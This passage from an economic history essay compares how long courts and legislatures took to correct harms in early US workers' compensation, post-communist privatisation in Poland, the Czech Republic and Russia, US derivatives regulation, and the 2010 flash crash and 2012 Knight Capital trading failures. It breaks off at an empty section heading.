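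On 24 March 1911 New York's highest court unanimously struck the law down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*. The court reasoned that making employers pay regardless of fault imposed a "liability unknown to the common law" and so took their property without due process (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation*). The judges relied on both the state and the federal constitution.

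The next day, fire broke out at the Triangle shirt factory in Manhattan, where managers had kept an exit door locked. It killed 146 people, most of them young women. The compulsory law had not covered garment factories, so *Ives* did not deprive their families of benefits. Within months, the fire led New York to set up a commission on factory conditions, and many new safety laws followed. The legislature could pass those as ordinary statutes, but bringing back compulsory compensation first required an amendment to the state constitution.

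Supporters tried to pass the amendment in 1911 but could not agree on a text before the session ended. The legislature passed it in 1912 and again in 1913, and voters approved it that autumn. A special session passed a new compulsory law in December 1913. Meanwhile, only one firm had joined under the voluntary law of 1910, and only 38 of that firm's 440 employees had signed up.

The amendment settled only the objection under the state constitution. Until the end of 1914, the US Supreme Court could not review a state court's decision to strike down a state law on federal grounds, so it could not correct the New York court's reading of the federal constitution. In March 1917, the Supreme Court upheld the new law in *New York Central Railroad v. White*. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to keep the common law as it is, and that employers and workers had each received something in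 exchange for what they gave up.

### Why the other states moved quickly

Most states passed compensation laws without waiting for New York or the Supreme Court. Nine did so in 1911, and 43 of the 48 had by 1920. Missouri's voters kept rejecting theirs until 1926. Many states avoided the problem in *Ives* by making compensation optional but taking the three defences away from any employer who declined it. In New Jersey, 90% to 95% of employers chose compensation.

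Fishback and Kantor argue that the laws spread so fast because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Employers would pay more on average but could predict the cost, and they hoped to recover some of it through lower wages. More injured workers would be paid, and without a lawsuit. Insurers would sell cover for entire workforces.

They tested this by estimating how much each feature of a state changed its chance of adopting workers' compensation in a given year, holding the other features constant. An existing liability act raised the chance by 7.9 percentage points. More court cases and more expensive liability insurance also made adoption more likely, and union strength had the largest effect. States with more dangerous industries did not adopt it sooner.

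The results support the argument better for workers and employers than for insurers. States with a large insurance business adopted early, but that relationship disappears once the other factors are included. Fishback and Kantor suggest that insurers opposed bills that set up a rival state insurance fund, and that this opposition would hide their general support. That is plausible, since insurers' new premiums were nearly three times the liability business they lost, but this gain does not show that they helped to pass the laws.

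Political reformers may also deserve more credit than this account gives them. States that voted heavily for Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party in 1912 were more likely to adopt workers' compensation, even after controlling for other factors. But more than a dozen states had passed compensation laws before the vote, so it reflects public opinion and cannot have caused those early laws.

Mutual gain also does not explain why the states waited until 1911. The old system had left families poor for decades without troubling most employers. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, preferred lawsuits until 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation only in 1911. The bargain became possible when rising liability made the old rules expensive and unpredictable for employers, who were best placed to block a new law.

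Even then, the groups fought over the details. Minnesota lost two years because employers and unions disagreed with each other and among themselves. In Missouri, some opponents voted for generous amendments, hoping the public would reject a more extreme law.

### What compensation paid and who paid for it

Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a widow with two children whose husband had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, value those payments at about two and a half years of his income. In the most generous states, the payments were worth more than five years of income. A 1915 survey found that only 3% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9% in Connecticut received nothing. Across all injuries, benefits as a share of payroll rose by 75% to 200%.

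Some workers paid for their accident benefits through lower wages. After the workers' compensation laws took effect, hourly earnings fell by about 2.2% in coal mining and 1.6% in the lumber industry. In coal, each extra cent of expected benefits reduced wages by about 1.7 cents, roughly the employer's cost of insuring it. Wages in the unionised building trades barely changed.

These workers may still have been better off, because they had struggled to insure themselves. As late as 1919, the insurer Aetna limited the death benefit it would sell a coal miner to as little as $250, while a doctor could buy $10,000 of cover. Families had saved against accidents instead, and they saved noticeably less where workers' compensation benefits were higher. Extra pay for dangerous work, which Shaw had assumed covered the risk, was a poor substitute for adequate insurance.

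Compensation laws gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but their effect on safety was mixed. One study found that deaths from machinery fell, although a second analysis of the same data found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, one study associated the laws with a 28% rise in the death rate, and another found a 19% rise. Factory owners could fit guards and watch a whole floor, but miners worked alone in scattered rooms and earned more by loading coal before they propped the roof. Once an injury no longer meant losing all income, some miners seem to have taken that risk more often, though better reporting of deaths may explain part of the rise.

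Fishback and Kantor conclude that the miners were not worse off, because they had chosen higher earnings over safety. That conclusion assumes the miners judged the danger correctly and endangered nobody else.

### Delay by courts and delay by legislatures

| Lag | Railway couplers | Accident compensation in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | About 1830, first steam railways, to 1890, federal accident statistics: 60 years | 1842, *Farwell*, to 1910, state commission's findings: 68 years |
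| Decision | 1890 to 1893, Safety Appliance Act: 3 years | 1910, findings to first compensation laws: months |
| Enforcement | 1893 to 1900, final deadline: 7 years | December 1913, second compulsory law, to July 1914, benefits begin: 7 months |
| Correction | 1902, appeals court's ruling, to 1903, amendment: under a year | March 1911, *Ives*, to December 1913: 2 years 9 months |

Recognition took by far the longest in both cases. An earlier start date for compensation would make it longer still, and counting the liability acts as recognition would shorten it by a few years. Lawsuits helped to hide the problem because each settlement dealt with one injury in private. Employers also had no reason to report accidents they did not pay for, and workers who complained risked their jobs. Once officials had figures for a whole industry or state, lawmakers acted within about three years.

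Judges created the harsh rules, but the rules lasted as long as they did mainly because legislatures left them in place. *Farwell* was common law, which any state could have overridden with an ordinary statute. New York's legislature rejected or ignored the unions' bills for two decades before any constitutional question arose.

A constitutional ruling was much harder to undo. Courts also struck down compensation laws for miners that Maryland had passed in 1902 and Montana in 1909, and the two states did not pass general laws until 1912 and 1915. But the length of the delay depended on what the judges had objected to. When the US Supreme Court struck down a federal liability act for railway workers in January 1908 because it reached beyond interstate commerce, Congress passed a narrower one that April. Aldrich estimates that a death then cost a railway $2,000, up from perhaps $200 before.

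*Ives* blocked compulsory compensation in New York for less than three years. Mississippi's legislature did not pass a compensation law until 1948, 31 years after the Supreme Court had settled the constitutional question.

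## Privatisation and market regulation after communism

Communist rule in central and eastern Europe collapsed between 1989 and 1991, and the new governments set out to replace planned economies with markets within a few years. Ministers set the pace of this change, unlike the spread of textile mills or railways, which nobody had planned. They could have waited until courts and regulators were ready, but Russia and Czechoslovakia chose mass privatisation, transferring shares in thousands of state firms to the public almost at once.

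Czechoslovakia passed its law on large-scale privatisation in February 1991. Citizens bought cheap booklets of vouchers and used them to bid for shares in two waves, the first ending in mid-1993 and the second in 1994, after the country had split. Most people handed their vouchers to investment funds. Czechoslovakia also passed a bankruptcy law in 1991, but it did not apply in full until April 1993. The Czech Republic had a securities law from January 1993 but no independent securities regulator until April 1998.

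Russia began distributing vouchers in October 1992 and finished the auctions in June 1994. Its first bankruptcy law took effect in March 1993, and parliament replaced it in 1998. A federal securities commission followed in November 1994, a company law in January 1996 and a securities law in April 1996. Until a 1997 law created a bailiff service to enforce court judgments, a shareholder who won in court had little means of collecting.

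Outside investors could not make up for the missing institutions. About 14,000 Russian enterprises went through voucher privatisation, and in most of them managers and workers were able to buy a majority of the shares. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 voucher funds with holdings in about 5,000 firms, and argue in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* that the funds had little influence because insiders were in control.

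In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) say they once recommended rapid mass privatisation but came to think that it usually leads to self-dealing on a huge scale, in which managers and controlling shareholders use a company's assets to enrich themselves. A country can avoid this if it already has institutions that control self-dealing, but an economy just leaving central planning is unlikely to have them.

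### Two securities laws

Poland freed most prices in January 1990, as abruptly as any country, but sold its large firms slowly. It had a strict securities law in force by the time the Warsaw stock exchange opened in April 1991. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares Poland's stock market with the Czech one. The two countries had similar histories, and international bodies scored them almost equally on economic reform and on the quality of their courts, which were mediocre in both.

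The Czech and Polish governments differed over regulation. Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, described his programme as applying the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago. Leszek Balcerowicz, who led the Polish reforms, thought the state was bad at detailed industrial policy but naturally suited to making and enforcing law.

| | Poland, from 1991 | Czech Republic, from 1993 |
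|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent securities commission | Office in the finance ministry |
| Putting shares on the market | Prospectus and regulator's permission | Neither |
| Company accounts | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and yearly | Yearly |
| Large shareholders | Must declare stakes, starting at 10% | No duty to declare |
| Buyer of over half the votes | Must offer to buy the remaining shares | No such duty |
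| Place of trading | On an exchange | Anywhere |
| Brokers | Exam and a duty of "honest trading" | Licence close to a formality |

The Polish commission concentrated on brokers, funds and banks, which were few enough to watch and needed licences to stay in business. It could also punish them without going to court. A broker could appeal to an administrative court, but the judges were slow and the commission's decision stood in the meantime.

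Glaeser and colleagues explain why this might work with a model of an official who must decide what to do about a suspect. The official can let everybody go, punish everybody, or investigate and punish only the guilty. The average payoffs to the official are

let everybody go: (1 − p)b

punish everybody: a + pb

investigate: b + pa − c

where *p* is the share of suspects who are guilty, *b* is how much the official values a just result, *a* is the career reward for each punishment, deserved or not, and *c* is the personal cost of investigating.

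Suppose a quarter of suspects are guilty, *b* is 10 and *c* is 3. A judge who gains nothing from punishing people (*a* = 0) gets 7 from investigating and 7.5 from letting everybody go, so the guilty escape. A regulator with a modest reward for punishments (*a* = 4) gets 8 from investigating, 7.5 from leniency and 6.5 from punishing everybody, so it investigates. If the reward doubles to 8, the regulator gets 10.5 from punishing everybody and only 9 from investigating, so it punishes the innocent too. Disclosure rules make investigations easier, which lowers *c*. If *c* falls to 2, the judge gets 8 from investigating and therefore investigates.

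An independent commission with a narrow job plausibly has a higher *a* than a finance ministry with many other responsibilities, and monthly accounts plausibly reduce *c*. Nobody measured *a* or *c* in Warsaw or Prague, so the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

### Tunnelling

Czech insiders emptied companies through a practice that became known as tunnelling. Suppose a fund owns 40% of a glassworks worth 100 million crowns. The managers of the fund and the glassworks set up a company abroad, and the fund sells it the stake, worth 40 million crowns, for 10 million, so the fund's investors lose 30 million. The glassworks then sells its glass to the same company below the market price, so the glassworks' other shareholders lose as well.

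Czech law did almost nothing to prevent this. The sale could take place off the exchange at any price, and the buyer could stay anonymous and did not have to make the remaining shareholders an offer. The bank that held the fund's assets had no duty to stop the transfer. Shareholders might read about the glass sales months later in the annual report, if at all, and usually had no legal remedy.

The Polish commission had fewer bad cases and responded to them aggressively. When the government privatised Bank Śląski in 1994, the bank's brokerage, then the largest in the country, favoured insiders when it allotted the shares. The commission revoked the brokerage's licence against the wishes of the finance ministry.

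| | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, end of 1995 | 65 | 1,698 |
| Listed companies, end of 1998 | 218 | 283 |
| Of these, on the main market | 198 | 10 |
| Private companies' first share sales for cash, 1991–98 | 136 | 0 |
| Money raised in public share issues, 1998 | $1.15 billion | 0 |

The fall in Czech listings looks worse than it was. Most of the delisted companies were on the exchange only because of the voucher scheme, and their shares had hardly ever traded. The lack of new issues is stronger evidence. Companies choose to sell shares when investors will pay a decent price for them, and in eight years no private Czech company made an initial public offering on the Prague exchange. Some companies did offer new shares to existing shareholders, but the figures exclude the money this raised.

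### What a comparison of two countries can show

Polish courts were no better than Czech courts, so they cannot account for the Polish market's success. Company law is also an unlikely explanation, because it differed only a little between the two countries. Poland scored three and the Czech Republic two on a six-point scale of shareholder rights.

But the Czechs also privatised faster than the Poles and listed far more firms, so the effects of weak rules and speed are hard to separate. Glaeser and colleagues reply that a small number of funds and brokers did much of the tunnelling, and a modest regulator could have watched them even with 1,700 companies on the exchange. This is a good argument that oversight was feasible, but it cannot establish what would have happened. Poland's economy also grew faster, which would have encouraged share issues under any rules.

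Poland compares less well on market size. At the end of 1998, Czech shares were still worth 24% of national income and Polish shares 14%. But survival on the Czech market was a poor sign of efficiency, because tunnellers had most to gain from looting healthy firms. This weakens the argument defenders of the Czech approach could make, that the government had floated everything and let the market pick the survivors.

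Hungary regulated more than the Czechs and less than the Poles, so it offers a rough check on the theory. Only five new private companies had listed there by 1998, and companies raised about $80 million on the exchange in 1997 and 1998, compared with more than $2 billion in Poland. The ordering fits the theory, but Hungary had also sold many of its best firms to foreigners, which left less need for a local stock market. The three cases make it plausible that early, strict rules helped Poland's market, but they are too few to show how much.

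### Loans for shares

Russia's most notorious privatisation began as a set of loans to the government. In late 1995 the government was short of money, and parliament had banned it from selling its stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that businessmen lend to the state and hold shares in large companies as security. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. They lent about $800 million and received stakes in 12 companies as security, including the oil producers Yukos and Sibneft.

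In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) describes the first auction, held in the Siberian town of Surgut. The airport closed that day, organisers excluded one bidder over its paperwork, and the winner was the pension fund of the oil company whose shares were on offer. At other auctions, the organisers' own front companies won with bids just above the minimum. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves.

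Treisman agrees that the auctions appeared corrupt but thinks critics have exaggerated the damage. The stakes amounted to 8% to 10% of a very small stock market. At October 1995 share prices, the buyers of Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel got a combined discount of $185 million, while the Soviet-era managers of two other oil companies got a discount of $542 million on shares in their own firms. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62% at the companies that went to the new tycoons, 46% at those that went to old managers and 15% at state companies.

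These figures are better evidence for private ownership than for the rigged auctions. The tycoons' oil companies started with the lowest productivity, so they had the most room to improve, and owners chosen in an honest auction might have done just as well. Few foreigners would have bid, though, because they expected the Communists to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the sales.

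Under the scheme, the state could have recovered the shares by repaying the loans. Boris Yeltsin's re-election removed the Communist threat about two months before the deadline. By then, some stakes had risen so much in value that the state could have borrowed the money, reclaimed them and sold them for more. Treisman guesses that it didn't because Yeltsin's advisers were too busy keeping the president alive through heart trouble to fight the tycoons as well.

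After the deadline, reversal became much harder. The new owners had money and, in some cases, television stations and newspapers. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) describes a dispute over their influence. One view is that the tycoons captured federal and regional politics, and another is that they were the only group strong enough to resist a predatory bureaucracy. On either view, the new owners had the most to lose from a correction and had become powerful enough to prevent one.

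The state later dismantled Yukos through tax claims, but that punished one owner and left the other sales in place. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around*, a 2010 Moscow Times column, calls loans for shares the most economically successful privatisation but concedes that political acceptance proved more important.

### Privatisation and male deaths

The countries of the former Soviet Union had an estimated seven million excess premature deaths between 1990 and 1995, four million of them in Russia. Men of working age suffered most. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared death rates across post-communist countries over time, adjusting for income, price and trade reform, armed conflict and other differences. It associated mass privatisation with a 12.8% rise in male death rates and suggested unemployment as one cause.

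Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, used the same data to challenge that conclusion. Critics' two main objections to the national comparison were that countries that privatised quickly may have differed in some unmeasured way that raised mortality, and that a link between national averages does not establish that the men who died were the ones privatisation had affected.

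A later project tried to meet both objections by comparing towns within Russia. Soviet planners had built hundreds of towns around a single enterprise, which often provided housing and clinics as well as jobs. *Mortality in Transition*, the project's published plan, describes how researchers started with 539 towns in European Russia and paired ten that had privatised their main employer quickly with ten that had done so slowly. The state gave up at least 90% of the firm's shares within two consecutive years in the fast towns, and less than half in the slow ones.

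*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) studies towns matched on eight measures, including earlier death rates, wages and alcohol poisoning. Interviewers called at every fourth household on a route and asked people about their parents, siblings and partners. This produced usable records for 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 had died between 1992 and 1998.

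Men in the fast towns were 17% more likely to die in those years than similar men in the slow towns, or 13% after further adjustment for drinking, smoking, poverty and marriage. The lower figure may be too low, because adjusting for drinking removes part of privatisation's effect if privatisation led men to drink more. For women, the estimates were similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

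Two checks strengthen the case. Death rates in the fast and slow towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s.

The evidence is still limited, despite covering 12,000 men, because the speed of privatisation varied among only 20 towns. The plausible range for the 13% estimate is 1% to 26%. Relatives were also recalling habits from 20 years earlier, and researchers had no local alcohol prices to test Treisman's rival explanation, that vodka had become much cheaper.

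The town data also count against unemployment as the main link between privatisation and deaths. In both groups of towns, 13% of the men had been out of work in the 1990s, and adjusting for occupation and education did not shrink the gap in mortality. Lost services may be a better explanation. Privatised firms stopped providing housing, clinics and childcare, and the local authorities that were supposed to take over lacked the money. If so, properly funded local services might have prevented deaths that a stricter stock-market regulator would not have.

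### The case for speed and the case for gradual reform

Supporters of rapid privatisation had two serious arguments. First, reformers might hold power only briefly, and their successors could keep any remaining state firms in state hands. Second, managers of state firms were already stealing from them, so a government that delayed sales until its courts worked might have had little left to sell. Gazprom's managers, for example, faced accusations of moving assets into their own companies while the state still held a large stake.

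Both arguments applied strongly to Russia in 1995. But selling quickly did not remove the managers, many of whom became owners of the firms they had been robbing, and it did not make the sales politically secure. Poland's reformers also had a brief political opportunity, and they used it to free prices and write a securities law before selling most of the large companies.

Gradual reformers would keep the old system running while a market grows beside it. China did this with dual-track prices in the 1980s. A steel mill might have to deliver 1,000 tonnes a year to the state at a fixed price of 600 yuan a tonne. It could sell anything beyond that at the market price, say 1,000 yuan. The mill's existing customers still received their cheap steel, so they had little reason to oppose the reform. But each extra tonne earned the mill 1,000 yuan, which gave it the same incentive to expand as a private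 firm. As the market grew, the government could shrink the quotas until they hardly mattered.

*New Comparative Economics* notes that China kept large state industries and yet grew faster than Poland, the Czech Republic or Russia, all of which privatised extensively. This comparison is weaker evidence about the speed of reform than it seems, because China began as a mostly rural country with millions of farm workers who could move into new businesses, whereas Russia had to reorganise an existing industrial economy.

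Dual prices also need a state that can enforce the quotas. Chinese officials made fortunes by buying at the fixed price and reselling at the market price, and anger at this profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989. In Russia in 1992 and 1993, traders with export permits bought oil at the controlled domestic price and sold it abroad for far more. The Russian government could no longer make firms deliver what the plan required, so the gap between prices mostly enriched people with connections.

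### Five years to repair a two-year reform

| Lag | Czech shareholders | Russian shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Mid-1993, first voucher wave complete, to 1996, government accepts need for reform: about 3 years | December 1992, first voucher auctions, to November 1994, securities commission: about 2 years |
| Decision | 1996, first stricter rules: months | November 1994 to April 1996, securities law: 17 months |
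| Enforcement | 1996 to April 1998, independent commission: about 2 years | April 1996 until after 1999: more than 3 years |
| Correction | The same 2 years, since the new rules repaired the 1993 law | Loans for shares: no general reversal after the September 1996 deadline |

The starting dates are approximate because insiders kept their first thefts secret. The Czech government took longer than necessary to recognise tunnelling. The American legal scholar John Coffee described it in a paper he presented in 1994, but the government was hostile to criticism of the stock market until 1996.

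The lags in Czech regulation add up to about five years, compared with 77 years for child labour in the mills. But the two waves of voucher privatisation took only about two years, and the worst of the asset-stripping, known as tunnelling, was over before the new securities commission opened.

Poland had almost no recognition lag. Fraud by company insiders was a familiar harm, and American regulators had been policing brokers and accountants to prevent it since the 1930s, so Polish lawmakers could act without waiting for Polish investors to lose money. The Polish commission also had time to learn its job, because it oversaw only nine listed companies at the end of 1991 and did not oversee a hundred until 1997.

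## Derivatives and high-speed trading in the United States

While Poland was drawing on American experience of policing brokers, finance in the United States was moving beyond the reach of the old rules. Banks built a vast market in private contracts made outside the exchanges, and computers began trading on the exchanges faster than any supervisor could monitor.

The private contracts were over-the-counter derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate, and "over-the-counter" means the two parties deal with each other directly. One kind, the credit default swap, works much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay.

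Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a carmaker's bonds. It buys a five-year credit default swap from an insurer for $100,000 a year, or 1% of the $10 million. If the carmaker defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the insurer pays the bank the $6 million it lost. The $10 million is the swap's notional value, which is usually far more than the contract is worth.

The insurer can get into trouble even without a default. If investors grow nervous after a year and new cover costs 5%, the bank's existing contract saves it $400,000 a year for the next four years. Many swaps let the buyer demand collateral roughly equal to that gain, which here is up to $1.6 million. The insurer has earned only $100,000 by then. An insurer that has sold thousands of similar swaps may face all these demands in the same week.

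### The 1998 inquiry

In 1974 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most derivatives. But *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, describes a new market in swaps that grew up in the 1980s and that no agency comprehensively oversaw. In 1989 the CFTC promised not to regulate privately tailored swaps between businesses, and in January 1993 it exempted most swaps from nearly all regulation except the bans on fraud and manipulation. The exemption did not cover standardised swaps or swaps that many parties traded on a shared platform.

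Five years later the market was outgrowing those conditions. The CFTC noted in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) that some swaps were becoming standardised and that firms were proposing central systems for trading them. The notional value of the main interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, doubling roughly every 22 months. Their market value was much smaller, about $860 billion. Congress's auditors had identified 360 substantial losses among the companies and public bodies that used derivatives.

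In the document it published on 7 May 1998, the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked for comments on whether to change the rules on matters such as capital, record-keeping and reporting. It proposed no rule and promised that any new restriction would apply only to contracts made in the future.

Other officials had tried to prevent it. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, from the watchdog group POGO, quotes notes of a meeting that April, which record a worry that the market "could flee to London" if the CFTC handled the matter badly. According to *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case on the dispute, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, all objected within hours of publication.

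They had one serious legal argument. American law generally made a futures contract unenforceable unless the parties traded it on a regulated exchange. If the CFTC implied that swaps might be futures, a party that had lost money on a swap could go to court to avoid paying. But Congress could have removed that danger by declaring swaps enforceable while still requiring dealers to report them and hold capital.

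The Treasury instead asked Congress to stop the CFTC from acting. Born (1998) opposed this that July in *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*. Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Even so, in 1999, after Born had left, a working group of the main financial regulators unanimously advised Congress to exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the commodities law. Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

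### AIG and the Dodd-Frank Act

The notional value of the world's over-the-counter derivatives rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. A London unit of the American insurer AIG was one of the largest sellers of credit default swaps, and its swaps covered securities backed by home loans.

The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG managed its risks badly and that deregulation allowed this, according to a summary in Insurance Journal (2011). State insurance regulators had no authority over AIG's swaps, although the swaps resembled insurance, and AIG had been able to choose a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. When mortgage securities lost value in 2007 and 2008, the buyers of AIG's swaps demanded collateral that it could not raise. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on 16 September 2008.

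Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's study of the Act's derivatives title, it was clear by then that the market had depended on the financial health of a dozen or so large dealers. The Act required standardised swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. Regulators then had to write the detailed rules.

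| Requirement | First took effect |
|---|---|
| Dealers report swaps to a database | December 2012 |
| Clearing of standard swaps | March 2013 |
| Trading of standard swaps on electronic platforms | February 2014 |
| Collateral for uncleared swaps | September 2016, with the last firms covered in September 2022 |
| SEC rules for dealers in swaps on single securities | Autumn 2021 |

The last category probably includes the contracts that did AIG the most damage, which would mean the rules covering them arrived 13 years after the rescue.

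### Would earlier rules have prevented the crisis?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC after the crisis, told the inquiry commission that derivatives had played a central role. In a dissent quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011), commission member Peter Wallison instead blamed decades of government policy promoting home ownership, and said the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, attributes the losses of 2007 to 2009 mainly to excessive borrowing and ordinary mortgage investments. It treats AIG as the only significant exception, and finds that even AIG had comparable losses outside derivatives.

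Those other losses weaken the argument that a regulator would have saved AIG. The company's insurance subsidiaries had lent out securities and put much of the cash they received into mortgage investments, and state regulators were already supervising those subsidiaries.

Wallison and the Cato paper are persuasive about the crisis as a whole. No swap rule would have stopped house prices from falling or banks from borrowing too much against mortgages. But earlier rules could have made AIG's failure smaller. If AIG had needed to set aside collateral from the day it sold each swap, selling so much cover would have been expensive. Officials also had to work out during the emergency who stood to lose if AIG failed, which reports to a database would already have shown them. Compulsory clearing would have helped less, because AIG's contracts were too customised for a clearing house.

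The 1998 inquiry also might not have led to such rules. Credit default swaps were then a small part of the market, and the CFTC had not decided what it wanted. Because of the resistance to Born, regulators lost a chance to learn about the market while it was less than a seventh of its 2008 size.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

While Congress was debating Dodd-Frank, the stock market fell and recovered within half an hour. *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010) contains an edited summary of the two agencies' joint report on the episode.

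Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

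High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. The extra trading made the fund's program sell faster, because its target was a percentage of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new investor wants to buy. Between 2.41 and the end of 2.44, the E-mini fell by about 3%.

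From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and increased their holdings by only about 200. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7% in those 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

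Trading in individual shares did not pause everywhere at once. Trading firms' own systems had stopped at different moments, and their staff had to decide whether the prices they saw were real. Many firms withdrew from the market. Orders to sell were then matched with "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that market makers post only to meet a duty to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

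Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman, an SEC official who worked on the report, was struck that the whole market could not find about $25 million to buy shares in such a company at a 23% discount. By 3 pm most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 pm levels.

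High-frequency traders got much of the blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini order data, found that they had not caused it and had traded much as they did on the previous three days. Berman agreed that they had not started the wave of selling but rejected the industry's claim that they steady prices. In the stock market, these traders accepted about as many offers as they supplied and became net sellers as prices fell.

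### Five weeks for a trading halt, eleven years for a database

Regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct half an hour of trading on 6 May 2010. The CFTC's page for the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September.

Investigators spent most of that time on data about shares. The E-mini trades on one exchange, so the CFTC assembled its records within weeks. Shares traded on many venues, each with its own formats, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine them. The investigators mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, because market participants told them that a reconstruction to the millisecond was impossible. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, told the Senate that the records did not always show who had traded. Finding out required a series of manual requests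 and could take weeks.

Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, began acting before the final report came out. Within two weeks of the crash, the agency proposed pausing trading in a share for five minutes, on every exchange, if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. It approved the rule on 10 June for companies in the S&P 500 and extended it in September to about a thousand large companies. In November it banned stub quotes and required brokers to put automatic risk controls on the orders they sent to exchanges.

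The SEC could move this quickly because the halts needed little more than a threshold and a few exchanges willing to program it. It also approved them as a temporary pilot, so it could start with a crude rule and improve it later. By October, Berman was describing a better version, which would block trades outside a price band but let trading continue within it. Exchanges introduced those bands in April 2013.

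In May 2010, the SEC also proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order from the customer to the trade. An SEC official told Markets Media that the staff had largely prepared the proposal before the crash. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. The older order-tracking system closed in 2021, eleven years after the proposal.

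Every broker had to change its systems to supply the data, and the exchanges had to agree on a design, a contractor and a way to pay. CAT LLC (2026), which runs the database for the exchanges, says the exchanges lent it $915 million and at one point sued the SEC over what the plan required. The SEC had expected about 58 billion records a day, but the average in the first quarter of 2026 was 788 billion.

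The database has helped investigators uncover wrongdoing, including a $47 million scheme in which insiders traded ahead of large orders. But no one can use it to supervise trading as it happens. To save money, the SEC agreed in March 2026 to let regulators wait six trading days for fully linked data instead of five. In April it opened a review of the system. *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which summarizes the review, lists cost, purpose and privacy among its subjects. The SEC is also asking whether to abolish the database.

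### Knight Capital

About a year after the new duty to control risks automatically began to apply, Knight Capital, a broker that handled around a tenth of American share trading, violated it with disastrous results. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update in July 2012.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The new software reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

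When the market opened on 1 August 2012, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders to fill them without any signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, which left it holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. The firm lost more than $460 million.

People had several chances to intervene. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

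Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

### What preset limits can and cannot do

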